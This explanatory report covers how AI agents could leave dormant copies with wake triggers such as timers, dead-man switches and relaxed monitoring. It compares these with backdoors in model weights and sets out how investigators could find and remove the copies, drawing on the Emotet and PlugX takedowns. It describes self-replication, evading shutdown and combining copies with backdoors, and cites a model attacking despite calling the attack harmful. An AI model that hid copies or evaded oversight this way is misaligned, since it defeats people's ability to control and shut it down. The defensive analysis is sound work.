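Backdoors and dormant copies both depend on a condition that ordinary tests rarely meet. If a trigger phrase appears in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Similarly, watching B's machine for a month reveals little about a copy due to start in three years. In both cases, normal behaviour during a test is weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

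Wake triggers and backdoor triggers differ most in where the rule is and when it is checked. A model checks its backdoor rule every time it processes an input, but B processes nothing while stored. A backdoor in B's weights therefore can't wake it, and activation probes have nothing to measure. Instead, the watcher checks the wake rule, usually with code that an investigator can read.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction within model files. Attackers can hide ordinary malware in a file so that loading the model runs their code, and malware scanners are the first defence against this. A backdoor in the weights contains no code for a scanner to find. A watcher is in the same category as the malware, unless it is a language model or follows instructions in plain language.

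| | Backdoor in a model's weights | Trigger of a dormant copy |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the rule | Spread through the weights | Usually a script, scheduled job or settings file |
| When something checks it | Whenever the model processes an input | Whenever the watcher runs, while the copy is off |
| What it can respond to | Only what reaches the model | Anything the watcher can read, including a clock or silence |
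| Effect of a near miss | Often fires it | None, if the watcher makes an exact comparison |
| How defenders find it | Scanning or imitating the model | Reading code, job lists and network logs |
| How defenders disable it | Retraining or deleting neurons, with uncertain results | Removing the watcher, once they find it |
| Who has created one | Researchers, many times | Nobody, in any documented case |

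The difference in the last row limits what these experiments can show about agents. Researchers chose the triggers, prepared the training examples and checked that the rules worked. This can take little material. Matsuoka cites a study by Alexandra Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, though the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. An agent leaving a dormant copy would have to choose a suitable trigger itself, without being able to tell what the world would be like when the copy woke. None of these experiments tested whether a model can do that.

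A backdoor trigger directly changes what the model does, whereas a watcher only starts the copy, which then reads its notes and decides what to do. The copy may find that its task no longer makes sense, or refuse to do it. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade experiments refused most instructions to copy itself, and a woken copy of such a model might also refuse to follow its own notes. Or it might go ahead, as Mythos 5 did in the British tests even after stating that its attack was harmful. High success rates for backdoors are therefore weak evidence of how reliably a woken copy would follow its original plan.

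### A stored copy with a backdoor

The two kinds of trigger can also occur together. Suppose a watcher starts copy B in March 2027, but B's weights make it harmful only when a prompt gives the year as 2028. Investigators who read the watcher's rule would learn when B starts, but not what makes it harmful. If they ran B in isolation with the correct date in the prompt, it might behave like a normal assistant, and they might wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

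This works like the "and" rule for two signals, except that the copy checks one of them after it has started. By then it has loaded its weights, used a GPU and left the usual traces. The backdoor couldn't prevent the copy from being captured, though it could make a captured copy look innocent.

Investigators can start by comparing the dormant copy's weights with the developer's original. If the agent copied its weights without changing them, the two files will be identical, which shows that the copy contains no backdoor that the original doesn't. To add a new one, the agent would have to retrain or edit the weights, which takes more computing power and skill than copying a file.

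A file that doesn't match isn't proof of a backdoor, because an agent might have quantised the weights, or stored them with less precision, to fit the model on a smaller machine. But quantising can itself be a trigger. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an attack by Egashira and colleagues in which a model behaves normally until a user quantises it. An agent that quantised such a model to hide it could activate a backdoor that somebody else had planted.

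An agent could more easily put the second condition in B's notes than in B's weights. A line such as "do nothing unless the year is 2028" needs no training, though anyone who opens the file can read it. Matsuoka also describes a hybrid, in which a weak tendency in the weights has an effect only when combined with something in memory. Testing the weights in a plain chat window would miss this. Investigators would have to run B in isolation with its own harness and notes, and vary the dates, messages and permissions it sees. They would control everything its trigger could respond to, but they might never try the right combination.

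If B, C and D share the same altered weights, they also share the trigger. Investigators who reconstruct the trigger from B's file would know what to keep away from C and D. But someone else could also discover it, and Matsuoka warns against relying on a trigger staying secret. That person could set off any copy that was already running, without having created the copies or knowing why they were there.

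## Responding when the trigger is unknown

Investigators who find active copies usually won't know what would wake the dormant ones. A response that avoids one trigger can set off another.

| Response | Timer | Dead-man switch | Signs of relaxed monitoring | Outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the network | A local clock keeps running | May fire | The watcher loses outside news but can still read local signs | Can't arrive |
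| Leave the network up | Keeps running | Stays quiet while heartbeats arrive | The watcher can keep reading | Can arrive |
| Stop the active copies | Keeps running | Fires | Little direct effect | Can still come from an accomplice |
| Announce that the threat is over | Keeps running | No effect | May fire | An accomplice may decide to send it |
| Announce that the search continues | Keeps running | No effect | Probably stays quiet | An accomplice may hurry to send it |
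| Wait and watch | Gets closer to its date | Stays quiet while heartbeats arrive | The watcher may mistake quiet for a lapse | Has longer to arrive |
| Remove the stored weights | Starts nothing | Starts nothing | Starts nothing | Starts nothing |

Removing a copy's weights is the only response that works against every trigger, because a watcher can't start the copy without them. But defenders can do this only to copies they have found. For the others, the nearest equivalent is to monitor every machine that could run a model and investigate any unapproved model server.

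The conflict between the first two rows gets worse as the response gets bigger. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers shutting down the global internet as one extreme response to a widely distributed rogue AI. This would block nearly all remote signals, but it would also interrupt nearly every heartbeat sent over the internet, and local timers would keep running.

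On a single company's network, defenders can sometimes block a wake-up signal without cutting off the heartbeat by allowing only the regular traffic that was already flowing. This fails if the signal travels in the same messages as the heartbeat.

### A case with three active copies

Suppose a company finds three active copies of an AI agent, A1, A2 and A3, on rented cloud servers. Network logs show that A1 sent two very large files to other machines last month. One went to an office server, where investigators find a dormant copy, B, but don't know what would wake it. The other went to an outside address that now belongs to somebody else, so there may be a copy C, and the logs don't go back far enough to rule out more copies.

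The investigators should preserve evidence before changing anything. They need to save the logs before they are automatically deleted, and copy the disks and memory of all four machines without shutting them down. They should also plan the response somewhere the agents can't read, since agents working in a company may have access to staff email and chat.

The next job is to find the watchers and isolate them. Unplugging B's machine could set off a dead-man switch, so it is safer to leave the watcher's connections alone and break its link to the copy by replacing B's weights with a harmless placeholder, as in a test of a timer. If the trigger then fires, it produces a log entry instead of starting the agent. If B is on a virtual machine, the investigators can also pause the whole machine, which stops the watcher and B together. When the machine resumes, the watcher may find several heartbeats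 missing, so the placeholder should be in place first.

Once B can't start, the investigators can keep one offline copy as evidence, delete the rest, and remove the scheduled job or service that would have started it. They can also cancel any credentials that only B would have used. They should wait to revoke credentials that the active copies share with B, because revoking them could set off a switch like Mini Shai-Hulud's. If there are several stored copies, the investigators should remove them all at the same time, in case their watchers check on one another.

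The company should wait until then to stop A1, A2 and A3. It should stop all three at once, because any one left running could replace the others. If a separate program sends their heartbeats, the company should leave that program running for now.

This last step is the most likely to wake copy C. If C has a dead-man switch with a three-day timeout, it will start about three days after the heartbeats end. The company therefore needs to monitor most closely in the days after the shutdown, when its staff may think the incident is over.

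### When speed matters more

This order lets the active copies run for longer. Suppose they do harm H per day, the careful order takes T days longer than an immediate shutdown, and it lowers the chance of a harmful awakening by q. If such an awakening would do harm W, the delay is worthwhile only if

qW > HT

For a two-day delay that lowers the chance by 30 percentage points, W must be more than 6.7 times the active copies' daily harm. That is plausible if those copies are slowly reading files, but not if they have reached a hospital's systems or are about to do something irreversible.

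H also grows if the copies are replicating. If every copy made another each hour, roughly the pace in Air and colleagues' tests, three copies would become 48 after four hours and 768 after eight. A shortage of GPUs and vulnerable machines would slow this, but two days would still be much too long to wait.

An immediate shutdown is also better if the active copies have noticed the investigation, because they could move or signal the dormant ones while investigators collect evidence. If the danger is less urgent, the company can compromise by blocking the active copies from new machines, payments and outside systems while letting their regular traffic continue.

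### Waking a captured copy or keeping it inert

Examining the watcher is usually a better way to learn B's trigger than starting B in isolation, because the trigger condition is in the watcher, which investigators can study without running B.

| Option | What it can reveal | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything inert and read the files | The watcher's rule, B's notes, and any addresses in them | Encrypted notes and backdoors stay hidden; the work may take too long if other copies are due to wake soon |
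| Run only the watcher, with a placeholder for B | Which sources it reads and what makes it fire | Its requests may alert whoever controls those sources; it may act differently in a test environment |
| Wake a duplicate of B | Whether B follows its notes, where it tries to connect, and whether it looks for other copies | It may escape, warn others, or recognise the test and behave well |

Isolation can fail, as it did in the four break-ins that Anthropic reported. A captured copy that got out the same way could attack real systems or send a signal to wake other copies.

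Waking B may also reveal little about C. B has only the information in its weights and notes, and investigators can read the notes without starting it. If B recognises the test, its answers could mislead them. Keeping B inert is therefore the better default. Waking it makes sense when the files leave a specific question open, such as whether B would carry out an ambiguous instruction. Even then, the investigators should run a duplicate on hardware with no outside connection and give it fake credentials and a simulated network.

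### Why the number of active copies can mislead

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider agents that earn money, pay for their own computing and copy themselves from one provider to another. A family of such copies persists when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies come online, and λ_takedown is the rate at which people remove them. If the condition holds, shutting down any one machine achieves little.

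A stored copy doesn't count towards λ_spawn until it wakes. In an invented example, each active copy starts 0.8 new active copies and leaves 0.3 stored ones per week, and defenders stop each active copy after a week on average. Takedowns outpace new active copies, so 100 active copies fall to about 14 after ten weeks, and the defenders appear to be winning. But if no stored copies have woken or been removed, there are now about 130 of them.

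Extending the condition to dormant copies requires one more quantity, the fraction f of stored copies that eventually wake and work. If s is the rate at which each active copy starts new ones, b the rate at which it leaves stored ones, and r the rate at which defenders stop active copies, the population persists when

s + bf > r

In the example, f must therefore be more than two thirds. Under the earlier figures for failing hardware, credentials and software, 72% of stored copies would still work after six months and 51% after a year. The population would therefore persist if its copies waited six months and eventually die out if they waited a year. Removing one stored copy in ten would be enough to make it die out in the six-month case too.

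Cutting off the agents' money would also affect active copies more than dormant ones. Qu and colleagues say that an agent can fund itself only if its expected income covers its costs, such as model calls and servers, though it needn't be profitable all the time. A dormant copy pays for little beyond storage, so it could outlast active copies that ran out of money.

### The removal of Emotet

Police have sometimes disabled or removed malware on large numbers of computers by sending it instructions through its own control system. They did this with Emotet, which criminals rented out to install other malware, and later with PlugX. Police took over Emotet's servers on 26 January 2021. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists eight participating countries and describes a network of several hundred servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's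 *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that about 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected since April 2020, including more than 45,000 in the United States.

Infected computers contacted Emotet's servers about every 15 minutes. German police replaced the malware on a captured server with their own file, which the computers downloaded as a routine update. The file changed Emotet's encryption keys and its list of servers, so the computers began contacting the police instead of the criminals. It also set a timer to disable Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021 by each computer's own clock. In SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, the police attributed the three-month wait to the need to identify affected systems and seize evidence. They were able to wait because they had already cut the criminals off.

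An analyst misread even this simple timer. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), of the security firm Malwarebytes, explain that the code counted months from zero, so an early report gave the date as 25 March instead of 25 April. If investigators made the opposite mistake with a watcher, they would expect the copy to wake a month after it already had. The police file also behaved much like ordinary Emotet before the deadline and contacted a police server, so anyone who only watched it run then would have missed the removal routine.

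FBI agent Newman (2021) explains in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* that the file reached only computers that were switched on and contacting the server. By 19 February, about 2,000 computers in the United States had received it. Worldwide, the police redirected more than 50,000 systems, according to the Frankfurt prosecutor Bertram (2022) in *Gefangen im Netz*. These figures don't give a success rate, since many of the 1.6 million computers may have been clean or out of use by then. But thousands of recently infected computers in the United States still hadn't received the file in February.

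Bertram says that the file the police used against Emotet ended its processes and its ability to restart, but left the malware in quarantine on each machine, although news reports said that the police had uninstalled it. The file also left any other malware that Emotet had installed. For a dormant AI copy, the equivalent would be removing the watcher but leaving the weights on the disk, which is safe only until something else starts them.

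The US warrants relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets one magistrate judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. The rule has been in force since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets*. Newman applied for a fourth warrant, to last 14 days, and described it as a precaution because foreign police had replaced the file. The German authorities used a "hybrid" court order that combined seizure with technical measures and covered newly discovered systems. Dutch police relied on a new law that permits hacking.

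### The removal of PlugX

The U.S. Department of Justice links one version of the spying tool PlugX to hackers working for the Chinese government (*Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*). That version spread through USB flash drives and contacted a fixed internet address for orders. In September 2023, Aimé and Meslay, of the French security company Sekoia, took control of that address for $7 and turned it into a sinkhole, which received the infected machines' requests for orders (*Unplugging PlugX*, 2024). Over six months, 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries contacted the sinkhole, but only 90,000 to 100,000 did so on any one day. PlugX didn't check digital signatures, so whoever held the address could give it orders, including a built-in command to delete itself.

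The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* gives the steps that this command carries out:

1. Delete the files that PlugX created.
2. Delete the settings that start PlugX when the computer starts.
3. Write a small temporary script to finish the clean-up.
4. Stop PlugX.
5. Run the script, which deletes the program, its folder and the script itself.

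The command removes the means of restarting before the running program, which is also the order suggested for AI copies. The FBI first tested the command to make sure it didn't affect legitimate files.

A court issued the first warrant on 28 August 2024, again under Rule 41(b)(6)(B), and the ninth expired on 3 January 2025. The Department of Justice announced the operation later that month and said it had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The FBI had asked the court to keep the warrants secret because publicity might lead the hackers to change the malware. The secrecy may have helped less than the FBI hoped, because Aimé and Meslay had already described the self-delete command at a conference in April 2024.

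Other countries had to decide for themselves whether to remove the malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for Sekoia's records of infected networks and 22 showed interest in removing the malware, but only ten did so. That campaign sent 59,475 deletion messages to 5,539 internet addresses, an average of nearly 11 each, possibly because several machines shared an address or because flash drives reinfected machines after the clean-up.

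The self-delete command left those flash drives infected. An infected drive in a drawer closely resembles a dormant copy, since it contacts nobody and can start a new infection when somebody plugs it in. Aimé and Meslay also designed a program that could clean drives, but it would have worked only on drives that were plugged in at the time, and it would have changed files on them. The campaign mostly used the simpler self-delete command. In December 2024, after almost four months of deletions, the FBI believed that many computers in the United States still had PlugX.

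### What would differ for AI copies

Both operations depended on infected machines contacting a server that the authorities controlled. A dormant copy with a local timer contacts nobody. A copy whose watcher checks signatures would ignore a forged order to delete itself, and a copy may have no delete command at all. Defenders would have to find most copies by searching disks and watching for model start-ups. Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual automated purchases of computing resources, which could reveal a copy renting a GPU after it woke, whatever its trigger.

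The legal basis could also be weaker. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) covers computers damaged without authorisation, so it fits a copy on a hacked machine better than one on a server that an agent or accomplice rented normally. Prosecutors might need a different kind of warrant for the rented server. Even the FBI's operations against malware worry Edgar (2024), who calls them a success in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* but says that the legal theory behind them has "frightening implications".

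Timing would be harder if the copies were in several countries. Some countries removed PlugX and others didn't, which did little harm because deleting it from a French computer didn't activate it on a German one. If the copies had dead-man switches, a raid in one country could wake copies in another where police were still waiting for a court order. The authorities would need to agree on the sequence of actions as well as the date. They might also disagree about who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

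Defenders could not prove that they had found every copy, but they could estimate how many they had missed. Suppose two teams search separately. One finds six stored copies, the other finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's copies, so it probably found about half of all the copies, which suggests a total of ten. Together the teams found eight, so about two are still missing. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all copies are equally easy to find. Both teams would probably miss the best-hidden copies, so the true number is likely to be higher.

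If the teams find nothing, the estimate doesn't work, and defenders have to rely on their own judgment of how thorough the search was. If they thought copy C had a 50% chance of existing, and a search would find it 80% of the time if it existed, one unsuccessful search would lower that chance to 17% and a second, independent one would lower it to 4%.

Under the earlier figures for failing hardware, credentials and software, a missed copy would still have a 13% chance of working after three years, which is a reason to keep the extra monitoring in place that long. During that time, the authorities could truthfully announce what they had removed and say they were still looking. This would avoid falsely suggesting that monitoring had ended, since a copy watching for that sign might respond when nobody was ready to catch it. A deliberate decoy would give the same false sign, but with people ready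 to catch the copy.
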